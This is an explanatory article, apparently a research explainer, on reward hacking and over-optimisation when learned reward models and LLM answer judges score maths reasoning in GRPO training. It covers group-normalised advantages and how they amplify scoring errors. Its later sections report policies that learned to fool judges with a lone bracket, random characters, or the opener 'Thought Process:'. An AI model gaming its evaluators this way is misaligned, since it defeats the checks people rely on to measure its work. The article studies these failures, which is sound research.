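# Reward hacking and over-optimisation when a learned reward model scores mathematical reasoning in group-based reinforcement learning

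## What does it mean to train a reasoning model against a learned reward?

When developers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model at mathematics, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a scorer rates each one, and a training update makes solutions like the highly rated ones more likely. The scorer can be a short program that compares the final answer with an answer key, or a second neural network trained to tell good solutions from bad ones. A score from such a network is called a *learned* reward. The network can grade a solution without an answer key, and it can grade individual lines of reasoning. But it makes mistakes, and training also reinforces the solutions that it wrongly rates highly.

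### One problem, one training step

A school-level problem is enough to show the mechanism. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 such problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. That makes 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, so each person gets 6.

The language model in training is called the *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output, so sampling from it several times yields several different solutions to Beth's problem. Suppose it yields the four below, and a reward model gives them these scores (an invented example, but a realistic one):

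| Solution | Final answer | Score | Score minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | 0.9 | +0.35 |
| 4 × 2 = 8 cookies; 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.45 |
| 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | 0.4 | −0.15 |
| Neat, fully explained working up to 96, then 96 ÷ 16 = 8 | 8 | 0.8 | +0.25 |

The average is 0.55. *Group-based* reinforcement learning compares each solution with the other attempts at the same problem, so the last column is the one that matters. It shows each solution's *advantage*, a signed number that sets how strongly the update reinforces or discourages that solution. (GRPO, the best-known method of this family, also divides this number by the spread of the group's scores.) The update makes the words of the solutions with a positive advantage a little more probable and those of the others a little less.

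In the last row, a wrong solution got a high score because it resembles a right one. The update uses only the score, not the reason for it, so the policy is now slightly more likely to write like that. One such update has almost no effect, but a training run contains a great many, and the errors don't cancel out if the reward model consistently overrates neat explanations.

### Four kinds of scorer

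How a scorer goes wrong depends a lot on what it has in front of it.

| Scorer | Input | Training data | Reference answer needed when scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | Problem and whole solution | Solutions, each with one right-or-wrong label | No |
| Process reward model (PRM) | Problem and solution, divided into steps | Solutions with a label on every step | No |
| Answer judge | The policy's answer and the reference answer, often with the problem | Either none for this task (a general language model with a prompt) or examples of matching and non-matching answers | Yes |
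| Rule checker | The policy's final answer and the reference answer | None; it is a program | Yes |

The word "verifier" can be confusing because papers use it for two kinds of model. Cobbe and colleagues used it for their outcome reward model, which scored solutions without access to the reference answer. Later papers use "model-based verifiers" for answer judges, which can see the reference answer.

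To train an outcome reward model, Cobbe and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a language model on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a verifier to output the probability of correctness. The answer key is used only to make the labels, so "4 + 2 = 6" enters the training data as a correct solution to the cookie problem. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged such false positives. They also found that a verifier much smaller than the solution-writing model still worked well, and suspected that it was relying on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than checking the work thoroughly. Coarse heuristics may be fine for picking among ordinary solutions, but they are more worrying as a training target because a policy can learn to satisfy them.

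A PRM is meant to catch the bad addition, because it scores that line by itself. Labelling the steps is expensive. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) and *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) both used human annotation of individual steps. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), the latter then fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning with the resulting PRM. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the annotators by continuing the solution from a given step and labelling the step according to whether the continuations reach the known answer. This is cheap, but it measures whether a step leads to the right answer, which is slightly different from whether the step is correct. A human would immediately reject "4 + 2 = 6", but continuations from that line would mostly end on 6, so the step could get a good label.

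In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reward models trained on step labels chose better solutions from 500 candidates than those trained on outcome labels, at every training set size. This result covers only selecting solutions, because no policy was trained against the scores. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* found that outcome labels are the better choice for getting correct final answers with less labelling effort, while step labels, or an approximation of them, help if the reasoning should also be correct.

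Answer judges and rule checkers have an easier job, since they only have to check whether two answers are the same, but they still make mistakes. A rule checker can fail to recognise a correct expression in an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule checkers often reject correct answers, and do so more as the policy gets stronger. It also found that judges were more accurate on fixed test data but easier to exploit once a policy trained against them. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which compared 13 answer judges with the rule checker math-verify on 168 cases, concluded that a strong judge matters most when the training answers are hard to verify, so a rule checker is enough for a problem like Beth's cookies.

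### Proxy reward, true reward, and two ways to go wrong

None of the four scorers measures mathematical correctness itself. Training maximises a score called the *proxy reward*, which stands in for the quality we want, the *true reward*. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the difference between them the proxy gap. Even rule checkers have this gap, because they give full marks to a right answer reached by worthless reasoning. An outcome reward model trained on labels like those of Cobbe and colleagues has the same gap, because its labels treat any solution with a correct answer as correct. It also has a second gap, because the model only approximates those labels.

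The true reward is impractical to compute throughout training, so researchers estimate it with an *oracle*, a more trusted scorer, such as a human grader or a larger model, that they keep out of the training loop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and trains smaller reward models on its labels, so that both the true and learned rewards can be measured exactly. In real settings, the oracle also makes errors.

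*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal. Suppose a policy ends its solutions by claiming to have double-checked the result when it has not, and the reward model scores those solutions higher. This is reward hacking from the first time the claim raises the score. The policy's accuracy may well keep rising, since the same training also reinforces many good solutions.

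*Over-optimisation* is a stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. In the example, it begins when accuracy starts to fall while the score keeps rising, even if no one has identified the behaviour responsible. Researchers can detect it by plotting the two rewards over training, but they find reward hacking by reading the model's outputs.

The literature does not separate over-optimisation from reward hacking this clearly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime in which true reward strictly decreases as proxy reward increases, and gives "reward hacking" as another name for optimising the wrong objective too far. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a policy as reward hacking if its true reward is lower than that of the base policy used for comparison. Suppose a policy's accuracy climbs from a base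 of 50% to 60%, then falls to 55% while the proxy reward keeps rising. The fall is over-optimisation under the first definition, but the policy is not reward hacking under the second because its accuracy is still above 50%.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter definition, under which a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite order. The paper proves that, if one allows every policy that chooses its actions with some randomness, every proxy is hackable unless one of the two rewards is constant, meaning it ranks all policies equally. The proof shows that such pairs exist but leaves open whether training would reach the bad policies. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave the case of limited optimisation to later work. The practical question is how far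 one can optimise against a given proxy before it stops tracking the true reward.

When Cobbe and colleagues used their verifier to pick the best of several solutions to a maths problem, accuracy improved with the number of candidates up to 400 and then began to decline. This was an early hint that optimising against a learned reward does not help indefinitely, although no policy was trained on the scores. They suggested that a wider search turns up more wrong solutions that happen to score very well. Training a policy on such scores adds to the problem, because the policy learns to produce those solutions.

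The standard precaution is a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy drifts away from a *reference policy*, usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The idea is that the reward model's scores are most trustworthy on outputs like those the original model would write, so the policy should move away from them only where the gain in reward exceeds the penalty.

### DeepSeekMath

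*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) with a learned reward. GRPO is now closely associated with rule checkers, partly because DeepSeek used them for its later R1 model. It is a variant of PPO, the standard algorithm at the time, that needs less computation. PPO trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average score instead.

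Shao and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on worked examples. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and to MATH, a harder collection of competition problems. The policy wrote 64 solutions to each question, and the KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.04. They trained the reward model from their own 7-billion-parameter base model, using data built in the manner of *Math-Shepherd* and labelled by rules that judged whether answers were correct.

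Shao and colleagues train a network to imitate a rule that can already decide which answers are right. They do this because a reward model can give graded scores. They compared GRPO with a simpler method that samples solutions from the current policy, keeps those with correct answers and reinforces them all equally. GRPO did better, and they credit its ability to reinforce and penalise solutions in proportion to their scores. However, the simpler method differs from GRPO in two ways, because it lacks graded scores and never penalises wrong solutions. They did not test GRPO with the rule's judgement as its reward, which would have separated the two effects.

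Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese school mathematics test that the reinforcement learning questions did not cover. The policy was trained to maximise the reward model's score rather than benchmark accuracy, so these gains are evidence that a learned reward can help. The reward model's errors did not outweigh its useful signal, at least over a run of this length with this penalty. However, both the model and the benchmarks are small by the standards of 2026, and final-answer accuracy does not distinguish sound solutions from those that reach the right answer by luck.

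Shao and colleagues also compared scoring each step with scoring the whole solution, using a model of only 1.3 billion parameters, and step scores gave higher accuracy. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small model on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 33.13% before training to 53.75% with outcome reward alone and 63.73% with process reward alone. Mixing the two rewards gave less consistent results. Nine parts outcome to one part process gave 49.30%, worse than outcome alone, which is odd if finer-grained reward simply helps. Some of the variation may be noise.

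To see what the policy had gained from reinforcement learning, Shao and colleagues drew many solutions per problem before and after training. The most frequent answer was right more often afterwards, but the chance that at least one solution was right did not improve. Training therefore seems to have made the policy more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time, which is also how they interpreted the result.

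Some learned rewards are still trained on rule-based labels. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the data for AceMath-RM, a more recent mathematical reward model, began with the same comparison of answers against reference labels. Another reward model then ranked the candidates, so its errors can carry over to AceMath-RM.

Shao and colleagues acknowledged that all the training methods they reviewed, including GRPO, treat the reward signal as correct. They doubted that any signal is reliable enough for that on very complex tasks. They cite an estimate that roughly 20% of the step labels in PRM800K are wrong, even though trained human annotators produced them.

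## How does comparing outputs within a group turn scoring errors into training signal?

GRPO turns each score into an advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. This removes some scoring errors and makes others much larger.

### The objective

For each question $q$, the policy writes $G$ outputs, $o_1$ to $o_G$. An update then adjusts the policy to increase this quantity, averaged over many questions:

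$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(s_{i,t}\,A_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(s_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_{i,t}\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\Big\}$$

The sums run over the outputs and over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each output, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens in output $i$.

The *probability ratio* $s_{i,t}$ is the policy's current probability of token $t$ of output $i$, divided by its probability when the policy generated the group. The ratio starts at 1. The objective multiplies this ratio by the advantage $A_{i,t}$, so the objective grows when tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative advantage become less likely.

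*Clipping* limits how much the policy can gain from changing one token's probability. The objective stops improving once the ratio rises above $1+\varepsilon$ for a token with a positive advantage, or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ for one with a negative advantage. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage and a starting probability of 10% adds nothing more to the objective beyond 12%. But the next group is sampled from the updated policy, where the ratio is 1 again, so a wrongly rewarded token can keep gaining probability from one group to the next. In DeepSeekMath, clipping had no effect because Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch of outputs, when the ratio is exactly 1. Clipping can take effect when several updates reuse a batch, but *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) proves that the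 momentum in AdamW, the usual optimiser, can still carry the policy past the clipping range after the advantage has stopped pushing it.

The last term, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}$, is the KL penalty. Everything the policy learns from the scorer reaches it through the advantage.

With one score $r_i$ per output, every token in the output gets the same advantage:

$$A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

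With a process reward model, Shao and colleagues pool the scores of all steps in all outputs of the group, subtract the mean of the pool and divide by its standard deviation. If $\tilde r_{i,j}$ is the normalised score of step $j$ in output $i$, the advantage of a token is the sum of these scores over its own step and all later ones:

$$A_{i,t}=\sum_{j:\ \text{step } j \text{ ends at or after } t}\tilde r_{i,j}$$

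Take two solutions with two steps each:

| Solution | Step scores | Normalised scores | Advantage in step 1 | Advantage in step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9 | +0.58, +0.58 | +1.15 | +0.58 |
| B | 0.9, 0.1 | +0.58, −1.73 | −1.15 | −1.73 |

The opening steps of A and B have the same score, but the update discourages B's opening step because a later step scored 0.1. This is sensible if the opening step caused a real mistake later, but if the 0.1 was a scoring error, the update discourages two good steps instead of one. The sum also has more terms in longer solutions, so many steps that each score slightly above average can give the first tokens a large advantage.

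### Four wrong solutions

Suppose all four solutions in a group are wrong, and a reward model correctly gives them very low scores: 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06.

| Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.017 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The advantages are the same as in a group with one correct solution and three wrong ones. The reward model scored all four solutions as almost certainly wrong, but the update reinforces one of them as strongly as if it had solved the problem. A correct binary checker would give all four a zero, and the group would affect the update only through the KL penalty.

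This happens because dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages a mean square of 1 in every group whose scores differ at all, whether they differ by 0.9 or by 0.0009. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this noticeably reduces the advantages only when the constant is large compared with the spread in scores. In the example, adding 0.0001 lowers the advantage of +1.73 only to +1.72.

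If the fourth solution has one slip at the end and the others are nonsense, it deserves the extra 0.04, and reinforcing it gives useful partial credit. If all the solutions are equally wrong, the difference in their scores is entirely scoring error, but the advantage is the same in both cases.

Groups without a real difference in correctness are common. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) sampled eight solutions to each of 24,998 problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each of four rule checkers gave all eight solutions the same verdict in 65% to 67% of the groups. With a rule checker as the reward, those groups produce no advantages. A reward model with finely graded scores would almost never score all eight solutions the same, so nearly all of these groups would produce advantages of the usual size. On problems much too hard for the policy, those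 advantages would mostly reflect which wrong solutions the reward model scores higher.

### Dividing by spread and by length

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticised GRPO for dividing by the standard deviation and by the length of the output. They proposed Dr. GRPO, which drops both divisions.

They object that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the scores barely differ. They had right-or-wrong rewards in mind, where these are the questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves. With such rewards, the weight in a group of 64 can vary by at most a factor of about four, because the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the outputs are right and about 0.12 when a single output differs from the rest, which is the smallest nonzero value. The standard deviation of graded scores has no such minimum.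 In the example above, it is 0.017, so the weight is 29 times that of an evenly split right-or-wrong group.

Without this division, the four wrong solutions would get advantages of −0.01 (three times) and +0.03, and a group scored 0, 0, 0 and 1 would get −0.25 (three times) and +0.75. The advantages from meaningless score differences would then be 25 times smaller than those from meaningful ones, but training would still favour the wrong solution that scored 0.06.

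AdamW can undo part of this improvement because it divides each update by a running estimate of recent gradient size. Fontana and colleagues showed that, without a KL penalty, multiplying every reward in a run by the same positive number leaves training essentially unchanged. Dropping the standard deviation therefore helps when only a few groups have tiny spreads. If the reward model's scores fall within a narrow band on every problem, AdamW scales the updates back up.

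Dividing by length creates a different distortion. Each token is assigned the output's full advantage, which is then divided by the number of tokens, so tokens in longer outputs get a smaller push. A wrong solution with an advantage of −0.58 gets a push of −0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, and −0.00058 if it has 1,000. The policy can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by writing more. When the advantage is positive, shorter outputs get a larger push per token. Liu and colleagues suggest that this bias may partly explain why outputs get longer during GRPO training, which people often read as a sign of deeper reasoning. They report that Dr. GRPO uses fewer tokens without losing accuracy in experiments with rule-based rewards. They also found that several popular implementations of PPO divide by length, so the problem isn't limited to GRPO.

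With a learned reward, dividing by output length matters most if the scorer overrates a very short output, such as an answer without any working, because the undeserved reward is then concentrated on a few tokens.

Fontana and colleagues describe a related effect on openings. If every output in a group starts with the same sentence and has equal weight, the updates to that sentence cancel exactly because the group's advantages add up to zero. This holds at least while the policy is unchanged from the one that generated the group. Dividing by length gives the outputs unequal weights. If the only accepted solution has 50 tokens and three rejected ones have 200 each, the net update raises the probability of the shared opening, although the opening doesn't distinguish the accepted solution from the rejected ones.

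### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

If a reward model adds 0.3 to every output in a group, the average also rises by 0.3 and the advantages stay the same. If it halves every score, the standard deviation halves too, and again nothing changes. A reward model can therefore be far too generous on geometry and far too strict on algebra without misleading GRPO at all, as long as it treats all solutions to the same problem alike. (Dr. GRPO keeps the protection against a shared shift but gives up the protection against rescaling.)

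Random errors partly cancel as well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect scorers, considers a binary reward whose errors depend only on whether the solution is correct. If the scorer accepts 10% of wrong solutions and rejects 20% of correct ones, a correct solution scores 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so the gap is 0.7 instead of 1. Subtracting the group average removes the 0.1 that every solution receives on average, leaving the right signal at 70% strength. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then rescales it.

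This is only true on average. In a group of eight wrong solutions, this scorer has a 57% chance of accepting some but not all of them. When it does, the group causes a full-sized update in an arbitrary direction. Over many groups, these updates cancel out because the scorer is equally likely to accept any kind of wrong solution.

Scoring errors don't cancel out when they favour a particular kind of solution. Suppose two correct solutions score 0.8 and two wrong ones score 0.5. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, as they should be. Now suppose one wrong solution ends with a confident claim to have checked the result, and the reward model gives it an extra 0.4. The scores become 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, and the advantages become +0.33, +0.33, −1.67 and +1.00. The update now reinforces that wrong solution three times as strongly as either correct one. The correct solutions' scores haven't changed,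 but their advantages fell by two thirds because the bonus raised the group's average.

If the outputs are otherwise equally good, even the size of the bonus stops mattering. In a group of eight where the only difference in score comes from the feature, the advantages depend on how many outputs have it:

| Outputs with the feature | Advantage with it | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
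| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

A bonus of 0.001 and a bonus of 0.5 give the same table. So if a reward model scores solutions with, say, neat headings very slightly higher, training can quickly reinforce headings on problems where the solutions' scores don't otherwise differ.

### When every output uses the hack

In the last row of the table, the signal disappears because all eight outputs have the feature. The bonus then shifts every score in the group equally, and any shift shared by the whole group cancels.

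When every output in the group has the feature, the zero advantages don't undo the hack. They push the policy in neither direction, so it keeps the habit it has already learned. If one output happens to lack the feature, it scores below the other seven and gets an advantage of −2.65, the most negative in the table, so training discourages leaving the feature out. A correct solution without the feature can still score highest in its group if the reward model gives more weight to correctness than to the feature, but a correct solution with the feature would score higher still.

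Xin points out that a group with zero advantages can still change the policy through the KL penalty, which pulls it back towards the reference policy. Once this produces some outputs without the hack, though, they score lower than the others in their group, and the advantages push the policy towards the hack again.

If the scorer still distinguishes good solutions from bad ones among outputs with the feature, training can continue to improve accuracy, and the hack is ugly but harmless. If the feature earns the maximum score whatever else the output contains, all such outputs score the same and training has no differences to learn from. The average reward will have levelled off near its maximum, which looks much like successful training. Fontana and colleagues argue that the training loss is also an unreliable measure of progress, because the advantages always sum to zero.

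### GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analysed GRPO with a binary reward. If the policy succeeds on a question with probability $p$, a success has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure has advantage $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. At $p=1/4$, these are +1.73 and −0.58, as in the earlier example.

Mroueh then considers an idealised training process without clipping, in which each round finds the exact policy that maximises the objective, including the KL penalty. If $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the success probability of the reference policy and $p_n$ that of the policy after $n$ rounds, the odds of success are

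$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\epsilon}}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability. The exponential is always greater than 1, so the policy always succeeds more often than the reference policy did, provided that the reference policy succeeds sometimes but not always. Starting from 25% with the very strong penalty $\beta=5$, success rises to about 35% after one round and settles near 34%. With the 0.04 that Shao and colleagues used, the formula puts success at practically 100% after a single round. Real training moves in small steps and gets nowhere near this. In Mroueh's own experiment, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters went from 21% to 37.5% on GSM8K after one pass through the training problems, with $\beta=0.1$. Problems on which it had never succeeded barely improved,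 as the theory predicts.

"Success" in this analysis means a reward of 1. The proof does not assume that the solution is correct, so Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO also amplifies false positives. In Mroueh's formula for the policy, each round multiplies the reference policy's probability of every accepted output by the same factor, whether or not the output is correct.

Suppose that on some problem the reference policy writes a correct, accepted solution 20% of the time and a wrong but accepted one 5% of the time, and that the scorer rejects everything else. If acceptance rises to nearly 100% and the split becomes about 80% correct and 20% wrong, both accuracy and the rate of undetected wrong answers have quadrupled. On a harder problem, the policy might never be correct but still have 5% of its solutions accepted. Training would then reinforce only wrong answers. With a perfect checker,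 training on that problem would leave the policy unchanged, because there would be no correct solutions to reinforce.

In this idealisation, accuracy on a problem can fall only if the scorer also rejects some correct solutions. The result therefore explains how a hack spreads, but not how it could displace correct solutions that the scorer also accepts. Two features of real training that the analysis leaves out can cause this displacement. First, graded scores can rank a hack above a correct solution, as in the example with the bonus. Second, a real policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so a trick it learns on problems it can't solve may also appear on problems it can. A trick that works everywhere is probably easier to learn than the mathematics of each problem. Gupta and Joshi note that group-based training has a theory of random errors but does not yet have a comparable one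 for exploitable errors.

### Errors that outputs share

The outputs in a group all come from the same policy and answer the same question, so they tend to look alike, and a scorer that misjudges one may well misjudge the others. This weakens a common argument for comparing against a group average, which is that averaging over many outputs dilutes individual scoring errors, because the dilution depends on the errors being independent.

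Across the 24,998 groups, Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between rule checkers' errors within a group (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.56). At that correlation, the standard formula from survey sampling gives an effective number of independent outputs of $8/(1+7\times0.53)$, or about 1.7 out of 8. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. The overall correlation was higher, at 0.66, for a larger Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, but that sample was incomplete and Xin treats the result as exploratory.

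If the figure is right, larger groups help very little. By the same formula, the 64 outputs per question in DeepSeekMath would be equivalent to 1.86 independent outputs, and no group, however large, would be equivalent to more than 1.89.

Xin acknowledges that problem difficulty could produce some of the correlation, since a checker whose errors are independent within each problem may still err on most solutions to one problem and few to another. The calculation also uses the checkers' verdicts without human labels, and Xin doesn't explain how it separates checker errors from correct rejections of wrong answers. Some of the shared errors it counts may therefore be correct rejections on hard problems that the model usually gets wrong. Xin didn't train a policy, and the measurement doesn't cover learned reward models.

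Correlated scoring errors aren't always bad for GRPO. If a checker wrongly rejects all eight solutions in a group because they write the answer as a fraction, the group produces no training signal. If seven solutions use a fraction and one uses a decimal, which the checker accepts, the decimal solution gets an advantage of +2.65 and training pushes the policy towards decimals. The second case is worse, even though the checker makes one fewer error.

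Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Plesner and colleagues reversed some of the rewards in training on programming tasks. Reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a run without errors, but reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is likely because reversing every reward in a group where all outputs failed leaves the rewards equal, while reversing only one gives that output a higher reward than the others.

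Group size seems to affect mainly how noisy training is. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) modelled training by tracking only the expected reward, and derived that larger groups reduce random fluctuations around its path without changing where it ends up. Their training runs with three models and two group sizes roughly matched this result. The expected reward in their model is the one the scorer assigns, so a larger group gives a steadier estimate of the proxy reward but no better estimate of the true reward.

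### Does group comparison itself reduce reward hacking?

Shao and colleagues say that GRPO's group-relative advantage "aligns well with the comparative nature" of reward models, which people typically train on comparisons between outputs for the same question. Such a model learns which of two outputs is better, and its scores may have no meaningful zero point, so it makes sense to use only the differences between them. This reasoning doesn't fit their own reward model very well, because that model learned from *Math-Shepherd*-style step labels. It is also a reason to think the method suits the reward model, not evidence that GRPO has a built-in defence against reward hacking, even though some scoring errors cancel.

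Comparing outputs within a group cancels only the scoring errors that the policy couldn't have exploited. If every solution to a problem gets the same undeserved 0.3, the policy can't increase that bonus by writing differently. An error is exploitable only if it favours some outputs over others, and the comparison preserves those errors. Dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges them wherever the solutions are otherwise equally good.

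The same cancellation can happen without groups. PPO subtracts its second network's estimate of the expected reward, and that network can learn to predict higher rewards for a kind of question that the reward model scores too high.

Experiments also show that group comparison doesn't prevent reward hacking. Among the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy trained with GRPO against a process reward model lost much of its gain in score when the researchers rephrased its solutions. Another policy trained with GRPO learned to produce empty outputs that satisfied a judge. Group comparison could still make hacking slower or rarer than it is under PPO. Testing this would require training the same policy against the same reward model with GRPO and with PPO, then comparing the true reward at equal levels of proxy reward.

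## How are models that judge the final answer gamed?

Models that judge the final answer only have to compare the policy's answer with the reference answer, but policies have learned to get full marks from them by writing a single bracket, a stock opening phrase or nothing.

### Why not just use a rule checker?

Rule checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three popular checkers on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to problems from four training datasets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the labels. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was about 99% or higher throughout. Recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, averaged 86% for the checker that mostly compares strings, and 92% and 93% for the two that can interpret mathematical notation.

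Some of the wrongly rejected answers were clearly equivalent to the reference. In one case, the reference answer was π/4 and the policy wrote 45°. In another, the reference was the number of ways to choose 4 items from *n*, and the policy wrote out the formula, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. A programmer could add a rule for each of these cases, but correct answers come in too many forms to cover them all. On a dataset of general science questions, where answers vary more, the three checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

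These errors make training less effective. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, correcting a rule checker's wrong rejections raised the policy's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

A language model can often identify differently written answers as equal, so it can serve as a backup to a rule checker. The rule checker runs first, and the language model judges only the answers that the rule checker rejects. This keeps the rule checker's reliable acceptances and recovers some of the correct answers it wrongly rejected.

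But the judge can now only turn a rejection into an acceptance, so any new error it introduces is a false positive. The rule checker also doesn't protect against meaningless answers, because the answers it rejects go to the judge.

### A more accurate judge that ruined training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested this combination by training a policy, the base model Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO and no KL penalty. The problems came from DeepScaleR, a mathematics training set. In each iteration, the policy wrote eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems. At each checkpoint, it also attempted 1,000 training problems, and GPT-4o served as the oracle that graded its answers.

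The first judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that the researchers used without further training. Adding it to the rule checker raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and made training take 25.7% longer. The reward stayed close to the oracle's.

The researchers then fine-tuned the same model to be a better judge. They took solutions by the 32-billion-parameter model, labelled them with GPT-4o, and sampled several judgements of each from the small model. They then trained the small model on about 20,000 of its judgements that agreed with GPT-4o. On answers that the rule checker had rejected, the judge's recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

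Training against this judge looked normal for about 450 iterations. The judge's reward then rose sharply, but the oracle's did not. Towards the end of the run, the oracle reward fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed, a clear case of over-optimisation.

The policy had found two kinds of answer that the judge accepted: single symbols, such as "{", and long strings of random characters. In one example, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's answer was only an opening bracket. In its written reasoning, the judge filled in the missing answer from the reference, describing the bracket as a set containing 0.3, and concluded that the two matched. In an example with random characters, the judge copied out part of the string and then declared it equivalent to the reference without comparing them.

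The researchers repeated the experiment on a second mathematics dataset, Skywork-OR1, and on the science dataset WebInstruct-Verified. They also tried general-verifier, a judge of the same size that another group had fine-tuned. The table gives accuracy at each run's best checkpoint, averaged over the six mathematics benchmarks for the mathematics datasets and measured on GPQA-Diamond for the science dataset.

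| Reward | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Rule checker alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rule checker + untrained judge | 57.3% | – | – |
| Rule checker + their fine-tuned judge | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| Rule checker + general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

These scores are from the best checkpoints, so the 55.6% on DeepScaleR comes from before the collapse. A developer who watched only the training reward would have kept a much worse model. On the science questions, even the best checkpoint was slightly worse than the policy before training.

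The last row suggests that fine-tuning does not always make a judge easy to fool. General-verifier is also fine-tuned and writes out its reasoning, yet it beat the rule checker on all three datasets. The researchers report reward hacking only with the judge they fine-tuned themselves.

Once such an exploit appears, GRPO readily makes it more common. If every real attempt at a hard problem fails and the judge accepts a response that is just a stray bracket, the update reinforces that response as strongly as it would the only correct solution in a group.

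GPT-4o is not a perfect oracle here. Its verdicts closely matched those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples, but those were ordinary solutions rather than brackets and random characters. If GPT-4o also accepted some of the meaningless answers, the true reward fell even further than the oracle reward. The collapse in benchmark accuracy is separate evidence that the policy got worse.

### Judges that only answer yes or no

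The judge in that experiment wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Judges that answer with a single word have failed in much the same way.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the judge was a much larger general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It saw the question, the policy's whole output and the reference answer, and replied "YES" or "NO". The policy, again Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on 30,000 general questions. During training, its outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of the trained policy's outputs contained only the words "Thought Process:". Almost all the rest were similar openers, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge accepted about 90% of these outputs.

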